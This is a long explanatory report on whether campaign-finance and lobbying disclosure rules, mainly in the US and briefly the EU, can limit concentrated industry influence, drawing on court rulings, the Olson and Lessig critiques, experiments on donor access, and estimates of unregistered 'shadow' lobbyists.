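# Whether transparency rules can constrain concentrated industry influence: evidence from campaign finance and lobbying disclosure

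## What disclosure rules require and what they are meant to do

Most democracies let companies, unions and wealthy people spend money on politics, and most require them to report some of it. A disclosure rule requires someone to report or publish facts but does not limit the conduct reported, so a company that files its lobbying reports on time may lobby as much as it likes. Much of the worry behind such rules is about concentrated interests, which are small groups, such as an industry, whose members each have a lot to gain or lose from a policy. A drug manufacturer, for example, will pay to shape a pricing law that costs each patient a few dollars a year. The patients are a diffuse interest. Each has little at stake, and they rarely organise to oppose the manufacturer. People have long disagreed about whether disclosure can reduce that imbalance. The question matters more in the United States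 than it used to, because the courts have struck down several of the spending limits that once accompanied disclosure rules.

### One contribution and one phone call

If an engineer at a technology company gives $3,500 to a House candidate on January 10 of an election year, the candidate's committee must ask for the engineer's name, address, occupation and employer. It must report those details for anyone who gives more than $200 in the election cycle, and the report covering this gift is due in mid-April. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law, then has 48 hours to publish the report, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020). For gifts of $1,000 or more in the last weeks before an election, the committee must report within 48 hours, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary of the statute.

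Anyone can search the database of disclosed contributions by donor, city or employer, so a reporter can add up what a company's staff gave to a candidate. The records don't include donors' reasons for giving or any conversations that came with the donations.

Now suppose that on the same day the company's own lobbyist phones a senator's chief of staff about a liability clause in a bill. The company's quarterly report, due on April 20, will show the lobbyist's name, a code for the general issue area, the bill number with a description of the clause, and the fact that someone lobbied the Senate. It will also give a single dollar figure for all the company's lobbying that quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) requires more than a bill number, because a member of the public should be able to tell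 from the report alone which provision the client cared about. But the form has no line for the senator or the aide, the date or number of calls, or whether the company wanted the clause in or out.

Traceability is how easily an outsider can link political money or contact to its source and its target. An outsider can link the engineer's gift to both. The phone call can be linked to the company, but its target can be narrowed only to the Senate, which has 100 senators and several thousand staff.

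### The legal channels

The engineer's gift is a direct contribution, the most tightly regulated kind of political money. Under the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, corporations may not make direct contributions to candidates. A company may instead sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions, mostly from executives and shareholders, and passes them on to candidates within set limits.

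A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and unions, as long as it spends independently of candidates. It must name its donors. A "social welfare" nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may also engage in politics, but it usually doesn't have to name its donors publicly. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Spending whose original source is hidden this way is called dark money.

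The dollar limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

| Channel | Limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Individual to a candidate | $3,500 per election | Donor's name, occupation, employer, date and amount, above $200 |
| Individual to a PAC | $5,000 per year | The same |
| Established ("multicandidate") PAC to a candidate | $5,000 per election | The PAC, the date and the amount |
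| Anyone eligible to a super PAC | None | Donors above $200, and the super PAC's spending |
| Anyone to a 501(c)(4) group | None in campaign-finance law | Some of the group's election spending; usually not its donors |
| Client to a registered lobbyist | None | Client, lobbyists, issues, chambers or agencies, rounded quarterly total |

Lobbying falls under a separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), which covers communication with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials about legislation, rules, contracts or nominations. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays for the work, the work includes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the person's time for that client over three months. A lobbying firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter, and a company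 with in-house lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying.

Under these thresholds, a person can lobby without being named in any filing. In an example from the official guidance, a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to press a Pentagon official about renewing a contract, but spends too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist. The contractor, which has already registered, must include the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its quarterly total, but it does not name the executive. Some advertising costs can also go unreported. Under the LDA's own accounting method, a company that buys advertisements urging citizens to write to Congress counts the cost of planning the campaign but not the cost of the airtime. People who lobby for pay without registering, known as shadow lobbyists, do not file reports.

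Congress tightened the LDA in 2007 with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act (HLOGA), partly in response to the scandal around the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. Official guidance listed eight substantive changes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Activity reports became quarterly instead of half-yearly, and lobbyists had to start reporting their political contributions twice a year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) explains that this second duty falls on both the registered firm or company and each individual lobbyist. HLOGA also covered bundling, the practice of collecting other people's cheques for a candidate. A committee must now identify any lobbyist whose bundled contributions pass a threshold, which is $23,300 according to the law firm Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026*. The contribution and bundling reports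 link the lobbying record to the campaign record, so an outsider can check whether the person who calls a senator's office also raises money for that senator.

None of these laws limits the amount of lobbying. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* attributes this to the First Amendment right to petition the government. It explains that Congress could regulate lobbyists by requiring registration and reports, without restricting anyone's access to officials.

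The European Union approaches the same problem from the officials' side. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly run the EU Transparency Register under a 2021 agreement. They make registration a condition for access such as a meeting with a commissioner, rather than binding lobbyists directly by statute. Registered organisations update their entries once a year and give their lobbying costs in broad bands, so the financial detail is less precise and less current than in a US quarterly report. However, commissioners and senior Commission staff publish the date, organisation and subject of their own meetings with lobbyists. A Brussels equivalent of the January phone call might go unrecorded, since it was not a meeting. If the lobbyist had met a commissioner instead, the public could learn which official it was and the date, neither of which the American form shows.

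### What the Supreme Court expects of disclosure

The legal case for disclosure in American campaigns comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld contribution limits and reporting rules. The Court accepted that compelled disclosure can intrude on freedom of association, so the government needs a substantial reason for it, and the Court found three such reasons.

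In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court gave three reasons for requiring campaign finance disclosure. The first was to inform voters, because the sources of a candidate's money indicate which interests the candidate is likely to favour in office. The second was to deter corruption, because a public that knows who a politician's biggest backers are can better "detect any post-election special favors that may be given in return". The Court quoted Louis Brandeis's remark that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants". The third was that officials cannot enforce contribution limits without records of who gave what. Disclosure informs voters only if they look at the records, and it deters corruption only if donors and politicians believe that someone is looking, whereas enforcement needs only competent staff at the FEC.

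The Court also conceded that publishing names would deter some donors and might expose others to harassment, a concern lawyers call a chilling effect. In the 1950s the Court had shielded the NAACP's membership list from the state of Alabama after the organisation showed that exposed members had lost jobs and faced threats. The challengers in *Buckley* had much weaker evidence, chiefly testimony from minor-party officials that one or two people had declined to donate. The Court left the rules in place, but allowed a minor party to claim an exemption if it could show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals.

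In 1976 disclosure worked alongside other restrictions, including a ban on corporate and union spending in federal elections. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) ended that ban for spending independent of candidates, reasoning that such spending does not corrupt. Eight of the nine justices also upheld the reporting requirements. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, treated the two holdings as a pair, in which corporations could speak and disclosure would allow "citizens and shareholders to react". *The Second Part of the Citizens United Decision*, by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, argues that unlimited corporate spending without disclosure therefore contradicts the Court's own theory. Later in 2010 a federal appeals court, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, removed the limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently, and super PACs followed.

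These rulings changed which purposes disclosure can serve. Super PACs have no contribution limit, so their donor lists cannot help enforce one, although the lists can still help catch illegal money, such as foreign contributions. The anti-corruption purpose is also legally weaker if independent spending does not corrupt. That leaves informing voters, the purpose that depends most on ordinary people paying attention.

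The Court went further in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Six justices struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, which for a Senate race had ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million depending on the state. The government had once defended those limits as a way to stop donors from passing oversized gifts to a candidate through the party. The majority found the spending limits unnecessary because contribution limits, public reporting, and the rules against earmarking a party gift for a particular candidate together already served that purpose. It added that the internet had made disclosure a much stronger safeguard. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reads the opinion as a hint that the Court is not ready to overturn contribution limits in general.

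The argument is strongest for parties, which report both their donors and their spending. It would be much weaker for a 501(c)(4) group. The point about the internet concerns how easily people can get the records, not whether they do.

In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) and *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), the Supreme Court narrowed the purposes that can justify limits on campaign money, and its 2026 decision applied the same rule. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) summarises the rule as permitting limits only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, in which a contribution is exchanged for an official act. Preventing undue influence on a politician's judgment does not justify a limit. Most of what people mean by industry influence is of this second kind, such as returned calls, a sympathetic hearing, or a habit of seeing a problem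 as the industry sees it. Congress cannot limit campaign money to prevent such influence, but it can still require people to report the money.

Even that power is somewhat less secure after *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), which concerned a California rule that charities give the state's attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The state wanted the lists for investigating fraud and did not plan to publish them. The Court found that California did not use the lists to start investigations and could have obtained the same information by subpoena or audit letter. It struck down the rule for every charity, not just the two that had sued. The Court held that disclosure rules of this kind must be "narrowly tailored" to the government's purpose, even if they need not be the least restrictive means available.

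*Bonta* was not an election case, and it left *Buckley* and *Citizens United* standing. But it made "exacting scrutiny" harder to pass, and election disclosure rules face a test of the same name. In *Buckley*, a group that wanted an exemption had to show a real prospect of reprisals against its own supporters. In *Bonta*, a poor fit between the rule and its purpose was enough for the Court to strike down the whole rule. Laws that make nonprofits name their donors when the link to an election is loose look the most vulnerable to challenge. A ruling in the spring of 2026 seems to move in the same direction. Techdirt, in *With First Choice Women’s Centers V. Davenport* (2026), welcomed it as further protection for anonymous speech. The Court thus relies on disclosure as the milder alternative to limits while making some disclosure rules harder to defend.

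### From a filing to a change in policy

*Buckley* rests on a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has several parts that can fail separately. For the January phone call to end in a less lopsided liability clause, five things matter:

1. **Who must report.** The call appears in a filing only if the caller meets the LDA's definition of a lobbyist and the company spends enough to register.
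2. **Whether reports are complete.** The company has to file, and to describe the clause accurately enough for a stranger to recognise it.
3. **Who reads them.** The reader might be a voter, but could as easily be a journalist, an investor, a rival company or a prosecutor.
4. **Whether those reported on change their behaviour.** The company might lobby less, or the senator's office might start taking calls from the other side. Either might also move to a less reported channel, a response known as substitution.
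5. **Whether policy changes.** The clause itself has to come out differently.

These steps can happen out of order. A donor who fears bad publicity may hold back before anyone reads the disclosure, so deterrence can work with very few readers, provided people expect some. But gaps in what must be reported are hard to make up for later, since nobody can react to a contact that no one had to report.

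"Constraining influence" also needs a testable definition, and there are at least three candidates. The simplest is that the industry spends less on elections and lobbying, after adjusting for inflation and including any unreported spending that researchers can estimate. A second is based on access, such as the share of an official's meetings held with companies rather than consumer groups. The most demanding is based on whether policy decisions still follow the wishes of those who pay when other people want something different.

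Spending, access to legislators and policy outcomes can change independently. Reported spending may fall because the money has gone to a 501(c)(4) group, in which case nothing has improved. It may rise because a rival industry has read the filings and hired its own lobbyists, which might make access more equal. A senator can meet with a balanced range of groups and still vote exactly as the largest donors hoped. Policy could even improve while spending and meetings stay the same, if legislators grow wary of a clause once everyone can see who asked for it.

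## The argument that disclosure alone cannot curb well-funded interests

A legislator will grow wary of a clause only if someone seems likely to find out who asked for it and to make trouble about it. A long-standing argument holds that hardly anyone will. It joins the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why large groups rarely organise to the law professor Lawrence Lessig's criticism of what he called the "naked transparency movement". Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

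1. When a policy benefits a concentrated interest at the expense of a diffuse one, the winners have good reason to fight for it and almost nobody has reason to fight against it.
2. Publishing who lobbied and who paid makes such a policy cheaper to discover, but each person's loss stays as small as before.
3. Most people therefore never read the records, and those who do cannot tell from them whether money changed a decision.
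4. Companies can gain influence without hiding anything, by getting meetings, by helping officials with their work, and by being able to spend heavily in the next election.
5. Influence of this kind has a large effect on policy.

**Conclusion:** disclosure alone will leave well-funded interests with most of their advantage.

Neither Olson nor Lessig put the argument quite this way, since Olson was writing about groups in general and Lessig mostly about campaign contributions. The argument is also only about disclosure alone, so someone who accepts every step can still want disclosure alongside contribution limits or public funding.

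### A rule that costs each person $6

Suppose a regulator is weighing a rule that would be worth $100 million to each of five firms and would cost 100 million customers $6 each. The firms would gain $500 million and the customers would lose $600 million, so the rule would do more harm than good. Suppose also that a serious campaign for or against it costs $10 million. Any one of the firms could pay for that campaign alone and come out $90 million ahead if the rule went through. The customers could match it by giving 10 cents each, but a customer who gives nothing benefits just as much if their campaign succeeds, so most will leave it to others. If only one customer in a hundred contributes, each contributor has to give $10 to save $6.

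Economists call this the free-rider problem. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, summarise the consequences Olson expected. Large groups whose members each have little at stake tend not to form unless people have another reason to join, such as compulsion or a benefit reserved for members. Officials who understand this may feel free to ignore much of the population.

In the example, disclosure might cut the time a customer needs to find out that the five firms had asked for the rule from a week to ten minutes. But she still has only $6 at stake. If a letter from her has a one-in-100,000 chance of changing the regulator's mind, writing it is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her.

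The arithmetic depends on everyone losing the same small amount and caring about nothing else. But some people write letters on principle, and losses are often uneven. A retail chain that stood to lose $20 million from the rule would have good reason to search the filings. A reporter might search them for a story, and an opposition candidate might find in them a promise to make to 100 million voters. Publication helps people like these a lot by making the information easier to find. Olson's logic therefore suggests that publication has to work through a few people with unusual stakes, not that it is useless. Some policies may have no such people.

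### What contribution records can prove

Lessig made his case in "Against Transparency", an October 2009 magazine essay that appears in full in Harvard Law School's *In The New Republic, Lessig warns against too much transparency*. He supported open government. He sat on the advisory board of the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for it, and he praised the release of weather data, GPS signals and figures on how well agencies perform. He objected specifically to projects that match the contributions politicians receive to their votes and invite the public to conclude that the money influenced them.

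One of Lessig's examples was an analysis by MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, of a House amendment that would have gutted a climate bill. Members who voted for the amendment had received an average of $37,700 from the oil, gas, coal and nuclear industries over about five years, compared with $11,304 for members who voted against it. The money may have won votes, or the industries may have given to members from coal and oil districts who would have voted that way anyway. The averages would look the same in either case. Lessig concluded that no amount of data could separate the corrupting contributions from the innocent ones.

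Lessig also expected readers of disclosures to assume the worst. As First Lady, Hillary Clinton had opposed a bankruptcy bill that credit-card companies wanted. As a senator, after receiving more than $140,000 from credit-card and financial firms, she voted for it twice in 2001. She may have had other reasons, including that she now represented New York, where the financial industry is a major employer. But such explanations take time to absorb, and most people reasonably prefer to spend their time on other things, so the suspicion remains whether or not it is true. Lessig thought that repeated suspicions of this kind would produce disgust with politics instead of reform.

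Lessig's remedy was public funding. Under a bill he favoured, qualifying candidates would receive a grant and could then raise as much as they liked in contributions of up to $100 per person, so that nobody could plausibly attribute a legislator's vote to money. Three months after his essay appeared, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* allowed independent corporate spending. Grants to candidates don't limit that spending, so the remedy would now do less than he hoped.

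The New Republic's *TNR Debate Recap* lists six writers who responded to Lessig's essay, including Ellen Miller and Michael Klein, who defended the Sunlight Foundation. Techdirt's *So What's Wrong With Transparency Again?* objected that nobody treats transparency as the end goal and that nearly everyone sees it as a first step. That is a fair complaint about Lessig's tone, but it accepts his conclusion that disclosure is not enough on its own. His prediction about cynicism is more open to doubt, since he supported it with anecdotes. He was right that nobody can prove what effect a single contribution had on an official, but researchers can sometimes establish causation across a large group of officials.

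### Influence that needs no secrecy

Access is the easiest kind of influence to test. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes an experiment that Kalla and Broockman ran in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House offices, all belonging to one party, to ask for a meeting between the representative and about a dozen local CREDO members. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email calling the members "local campaign donors", while the email to the other 127 called them only "local constituents". All of the members had donated to political campaigns, but the email didn't claim that any of them had given money to the representative.

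| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The donor label had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a large effect on who attended. The percentages are based on small numbers. Eight offices offered "donors" the member or the chief of staff, and three offered "constituents" the same, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though it is unlikely to be due to chance. Kalla and Broockman also could not tell why offices reacted as they did. Staff may have hoped for contributions, assumed donors were better informed, or read the email as a sign that the group cared more. The experiment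 also does not show that access changed policy. Nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal shares across the two groups, and the bill never came to a vote.

The group itself told the offices about the donations. This matters for the argument about disclosure because a donor who wants a meeting has good reason to advertise the giving, and a public record of it is no obstacle.

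Much lobbying is just as open. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) try to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. That would be a waste if their job were to buy votes or change minds. Contributions are also oddly small for bribes. The median PAC contribution was well under $1,000, and a study of the 1985 farm bill found that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 while Congress debated it.

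Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists give allied legislators free help. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to pursue them all, while a lobbyist works on one issue all year. The lobbyist can offer policy analysis, a draft amendment, a speech, or a count of likely votes. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because the legislator's office has to put in its own time to use it.

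Suppose an office has 100 staff hours and would normally spend 20 of them on crop prices and 80 on everything else. If a farm lobbyist adds an hour of expert work for every hour the office spends on crop prices, staff time goes further on that issue than on any other. The office might raise its own time on crop prices to 30 hours, get 60 hours' worth of work done, and have 70 hours left for everything else. An aide puts down a file on, say, school lunches and may not get back to it. The office now puts more of its effort into the issue that came with free help, even though the legislator always wanted higher crop prices and has not changed her mind about anything.

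This kind of influence may even work better in public. A legislator will rely on a lobbyist's draft only if she is confident that the group shares her goals, and Hall and Deardorff note that a group's testimony, reports and press releases usually make its goals clear. If a newspaper reported that the farm lobby had drafted her amendment, she could truthfully reply that she had asked experts for help with a cause she had always supported.

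Lessig himself came to hold a similar view. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) includes a summary by the journalist Matt Yglesias in which "no one is bribed, but the political process is corrupted" as legislators come to rely on lobbyists' help and so give more time to the causes they share with wealthy groups.

Whether such help favours industry depends on who can afford to give it. Hall and Deardorff stress that public interest groups can, and that legislators welcome groups with no campaign money if their research is reliable. But resources are very unequal. In their review *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Richter (2013) cite a 2004 estimate that corporations and trade associations accounted for more than 84 percent of interest groups' spending on federal lobbying, and membership groups organised around an issue or ideology for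 2 percent. Disclosure has made that gap visible but has not given the smaller groups more staff.

A company can also gain influence from money it hasn't spent. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a legislator may look after someone who once donated to an opponent so that the donor doesn't do it again. They borrow a comparison with police who decide that guns play little part in robbery because robbers seldom fire them. Contribution records have a similar gap, since they show money given but not the threat of giving it. If an industry's super PAC reports $50 million in the bank, and a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming its target, the super PAC may never spend a dollar in her district, and disclosing its balance would have helped make the threat believable.

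Richard Painter, George W. Bush's chief White House ethics lawyer, describes the long-run result as dependency. He argued in an interview with Davari, *How Campaign Money Creates Dependency and why Disclosure Alone Cannot Fix It*, that a lawmaker who relies on an industry for a large share of her election support will avoid crossing it even if nobody ever mentions a deal. He proposed testing this by finding the members who get about 25 percent or more of all their election support, including outside spending, from one industry, and seeing whether they ever vote against it. The 25 percent figure is a guess, and a low rate of opposition would leave Lessig's problem unsolved, because industries prefer to fund people who agree with them. Votes that changed after an industry's share had risen would be better evidence.

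### How far money decides policy

The best-known evidence that money dominates comes from Gilens and Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They then estimated how closely the outcome followed the views of people at the middle of the income distribution, the views of people at the 90th percentile, and the positions of interest groups. Each predicted policy on its own. When they put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Business groups had substantial independent influence, and mass-membership groups had little or none.

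Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for it. They had called their test "tentative and preliminary", and it drew serious criticism. Bashir (2015) pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. Even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, the correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78, which makes it hard for any model to separate their influence on policy. Bashir simulated data in which the true coefficient for middle-income influence was about 0.4, and the method still estimated it at roughly zero in more than a fifth of the trials. In the original data, when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. The whole model accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

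Bashir's simulation covers only the two income groups, so it does not challenge the estimate for interest groups. That estimate matters more here, because this report concerns the influence of industries rather than of individuals at the 90th income percentile. Still, a model that leaves 93 percent of the variation unexplained is weak support for the claim that well-funded interest groups usually get the policies they want.

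*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 randomly selected issues before Congress between 1999 and 2001. However, it found no meaningful relationship between how much a side spent and whether it won, according to cainhillier's blog post about lobbying by technology firms, *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*. The post also describes interviews that another political scientist, Mahoney, conducted with American lobbyists, covering 65 cases. Of those defending the status quo, 81 percent reported at least some success, against 41 percent of those seeking change. Sixty percent got everything they wanted on niche issues, but only 7 percent did on issues affecting the whole system. Forty percent fully reached their goals where the press had run no stories, but none did where it had run more than 50.

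Several explanations could reconcile this evidence with a belief in the power of money. Rich groups often oppose other rich groups, so their spending may cancel out. A company may spend most when it is losing. The status quo, which is so hard to change, may itself be the product of earlier lobbying. And a sample of issues before Congress omits any that an industry kept off the agenda. These explanations are plausible, but with enough of them, no result could count against the theory. The simpler interpretation is that money seldom decides large public disputes.

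Newer studies suggest that earlier research missed donors' influence because it focused on recorded votes rather than less visible decisions. Weschle's *Campaign Finance* reviews decades of research that compared contributions with recorded votes and mostly found no effect. In a 2003 survey of 36 such studies, about three-quarters of the estimates showed no effect or the opposite of what donors would want, although a later analysis that pooled the results did find an effect. More recent work on less visible decisions uses experiments, close elections and changes in the law to separate causation from correlation. After a firm donates to a politician, that politician is 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to work on bills the firm is lobbying on. A senator for whom a lobbying group hosts a fundraiser is more likely to propose amendments that closely resemble the group's own wording. Nuclear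 power firms that donate face less monitoring from their regulator.

Weschle concludes that contributions do buy access and favours, and that the old view of campaign money as nearly harmless can no longer be defended. But studies that isolate the effect of contributions on American companies' profits or share prices usually find none, and one ruled out any gain above 0.3 percent of a firm's value from a single race. These favours may often be small compared with the size of the company.

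Weschle's review cites Kaplan and colleagues (2019), who found that in ordinary times legislators' votes were not correlated with the contributions they received. After natural disasters, when the press and the public were paying attention to other things, legislators became more likely to vote the way their donors wanted. Taken with Mahoney's figures on press coverage, this suggests that the fifth step of the argument is too strong as a general claim but about right for obscure decisions. Supporters of disclosure can take some encouragement from the result, since it implies that public attention restrains donors' influence. But the contribution records were also available during the disasters, so their availability alone did not prevent the change in voting.

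### Replies to the argument

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reply with evidence from outside politics. Their book *Full Disclosure*, which Lessig's essay quotes at length, examines fifteen policies that require companies or agencies to publish standardised facts. They argue that such policies work when readers can compare the information and use it in decisions they already make. Someone buying a car, for example, has to choose one anyway, can see from fuel economy labels that 36 miles per gallon beats 21, and keeps the savings. Olson's problem doesn't arise, because the buyer doesn't need anyone else to act.

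When Louis Brandeis praised sunlight as a disinfectant in his 1914 book about bankers, he wanted them to publish their commissions so that investors could judge what a security was worth. Voters have a harder time using political records this way. They regularly choose between candidates, but one vote covers hundreds of issues, and each voter shares the benefits of a good choice with everyone else. Lobbying reports fit more easily into the work of reporters and legislative aides. A reporter decides every week what to investigate, and an aide who has just received a helpful draft amendment might want to know who else has been working on it. On this view, filings should suit those readers, and disclosure could work even if the general public never looked at it.

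Zerbini (2026) replies in *The Case for Lobbying Transparency* with a theoretical model in which voters gain simply from knowing that lobbying took place. An official chooses between two policies, one of which is right. Competent officials know which it is, and incompetent ones have only a rough idea. An interest group always prefers the policy that is less likely to be right, and it sometimes gets the chance to show the official evidence designed to favour that policy. The voter wants good policy and competent officials, but has to vote before finding out whether the official chose correctly.

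When the official picks the group's policy, the voter revises her belief that the official is competent:

belief = (C × R) ÷ (C × R + (1 − C) × L)

Here C is the share of officials who are competent and R is the chance that the group's policy is right, which is also how often a competent official picks it. L is how often an incompetent official picks it.

Suppose half of officials are competent and the group's policy has a 0.4 chance of being right. If an incompetent official picks that policy 40 percent of the time, the same rate as a competent one, the voter's belief that the official is competent stays at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.20), or 0.50, after she sees the choice. If lobbying raises the incompetent official's rate to 55 percent, her belief falls to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.275), or 0.42. If the official picks the other policy after being lobbied, her belief rises to 0.57.

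With disclosure, the voter knows which of these calculations to use. Without it, a voter who thought there was a fifty-fifty chance that lobbying had happened would have to use the average rate of 47.5 percent, and would arrive at 0.46 whether or not it had. That figure is too generous to the official who gave in to the group and too harsh on the one who reached the same decision alone.

The example assumes the 40 and 55 percent and shows only how the voter updates her belief. In the full model, officials and the group anticipate what the voter will do and change their behaviour. Without lobbying, an incompetent official is tempted to reject the group's policy just to look competent, which Zerbini calls pandering. If the voter can see that nobody lobbied, she can be more forgiving, and the official panders less. If she can see that the group did lobby, she votes out any official who chose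 its policy, so the group needs evidence at least as informative as before to persuade an official to choose it. Officials therefore make the right choice more often.

That result is good for voters, but it doesn't quite constrain the group. In the basic version of the model, officials adopt the group's favoured policy more often with disclosure than without it, because they stop rejecting it for show. Zerbini suggests that a strong lobby might therefore support disclosure. People who worry about how many decisions go an industry's way will find little reassurance in the model.

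The result also depends on the voter taking in the information without effort. She knows what the group wants and how often each type of official chooses each policy, and she votes on this one issue. A real voter who never opens the lobbying register is in the same position as a voter without one. Zerbini presents the model as an account of prominent issues, where voters already follow the decision. Experiments can test how closely real voters behave like the one in the model. The model is much less informative about the $6 rule, which most of the 100 million customers would never hear of.

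Zerbini finds that a voter needs to know whether a particular group lobbied her official, and gains nothing further from learning what the group told the official. Even an attentive American voter would have trouble learning this from reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, because they name the chamber or agency that the group contacted, not the official.

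## What goes unreported and how filings are checked

Some people who are paid to influence Congress file nothing at all, which the law often allows. This leaves a larger gap in the record than a filing that omits an official's name. Government auditors check only registered lobbyists, though researchers have tried to estimate how many others are missing from the register.

### How a paid advocate can stay off the register

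The LDA's 20 percent threshold applies to the total time a person spends on one client, so work other than lobbying for that client can lower the percentage. Suppose a former senator at a law firm works 200 hours in a quarter for a drug manufacturer and spends 45 of them on lobbying. That is 22.5 percent, so the firm must list him as a lobbyist. If the manufacturer also buys 30 hours of his advice on a merger, the share drops to 19.6 percent and the firm can leave him out, even though he made the same calls to the same former colleagues.

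The Act partly covers advice to other lobbyists. Research, planning and coordination count as lobbying activity when they support a contact with an official, so an hour spent preparing a colleague's phone call counts towards the 20 percent threshold. But a person must also make more than one contact for the client to count as a lobbyist. A former committee chair could spend every working day telling registered colleagues whom to call and which argument will work without having to register, as long as she never contacted officials herself.

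The practice is nicknamed the "Daschle loophole" after Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader. After leaving Congress, he worked for years at firms that lobby, without registering as a lobbyist.

Outsiders can't check whether a firm has counted its employees' lobbying time honestly. The public has no access to time records for people the firm leaves off its filings. GAO notes that lobbyists don't have to create or keep documents to support even the reports they do file, although official guidance recommends keeping them for six years.

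### Estimates of how many lobbyists are missing

The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas looked for unregistered lobbyists in a commercial directory of people who work in Washington advocacy. It had 31,967 entries in 2012. They drew a random sample of 367 and classed 285 as lobbyists. Most of the others worked on elections. LaPira and Thomas's *Shadow Lobbyists* sets out how many of the 285 were on the official register, and scales the results up to the whole directory:

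| Status in 2012 | People in sample | Share | Estimated number in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and active | 136 | 47.7% | 11,850 |
| Registered but inactive that year | 52 | 18.2% | 4,531 |
| Unregistered | 97 | 34.0% | 8,452 |

The estimate for active lobbyists is within about 5 percent of the true figure of 12,389, which suggests that the sample was sound. LaPira and Thomas counted the other two groups as shadow lobbyists. Together, these groups total nearly 13,000 people, slightly more than the number of active lobbyists.

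That total depends on the definition of lobbying. The LDA's definition is based on hours and contacts, which a directory entry does not record, so the sample cannot separate people who broke the law from people who stayed under the threshold. Some of the 52 inactive lobbyists may also have stopped lobbying. The figures are therefore better evidence of whom the law covers than of how many people break it.

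LaPira and Thomas also estimate how much lobbying spending goes unreported. Reported spending came to $3.33 billion in 2012, or about $268,000 per registered lobbyist. If each shadow lobbyist accounted for the same amount, another $3.49 billion went unreported, and the total was $6.67 billion.

This figure is probably too high. If unregistered lobbyists kept to the 20 percent rule and each did a fifth as much lobbying as a registered colleague, the missing amount would be about $0.7 billion. Some of that may already be reported, because when a client pays a registered firm to lobby, the firm's reported income should cover the whole job, including work by staff it doesn't name.

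The economist Mirko Draca used that overlap to detect shadow lobbyists. If an unregistered insider brings in lobbying business, the firm's reported lobbying revenue should rise when she arrives. Draca (2015), in *Empirical Research on the Revolving Door*, describes joint work with Christian Fons-Rosen on 118 firms. They matched the firms' revenue for each half-year with career records for former members of Congress and congressional staff who worked there but had never registered. In simplified form, their model was:

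ln(revenue) = firm's usual level + β × unregistered insiders + γ × registered lobbyists + effect of the half-year + error

The model allows each firm its own usual level of revenue, so it tests whether a firm earns more in periods when it has more insiders, rather than comparing large firms with small ones. The coefficient β is roughly the percentage by which revenue rises with each extra unregistered insider.

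Each additional unregistered insider at a firm was associated with about 23 percent more revenue, or 11 percent more after Draca and Fons-Rosen accounted for the firm's registered lobbyists. An unregistered former staffer was associated with about 10 percent more revenue, and an unregistered former member of Congress with 18 to 21 percent more. For a firm that earned $2 million from lobbying in a half-year, these differences amount to roughly $200,000 and $400,000.

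A registered former staffer was associated with a 7.8 percent rise in revenue. An equally able person who spent less than a fifth of her time lobbying might be expected to add about 1.6 percent, but the estimate for unregistered former staffers was 9.7 percent. Draca concludes that either the unregistered staffers are far more productive or firms are not following the spirit of the rule.

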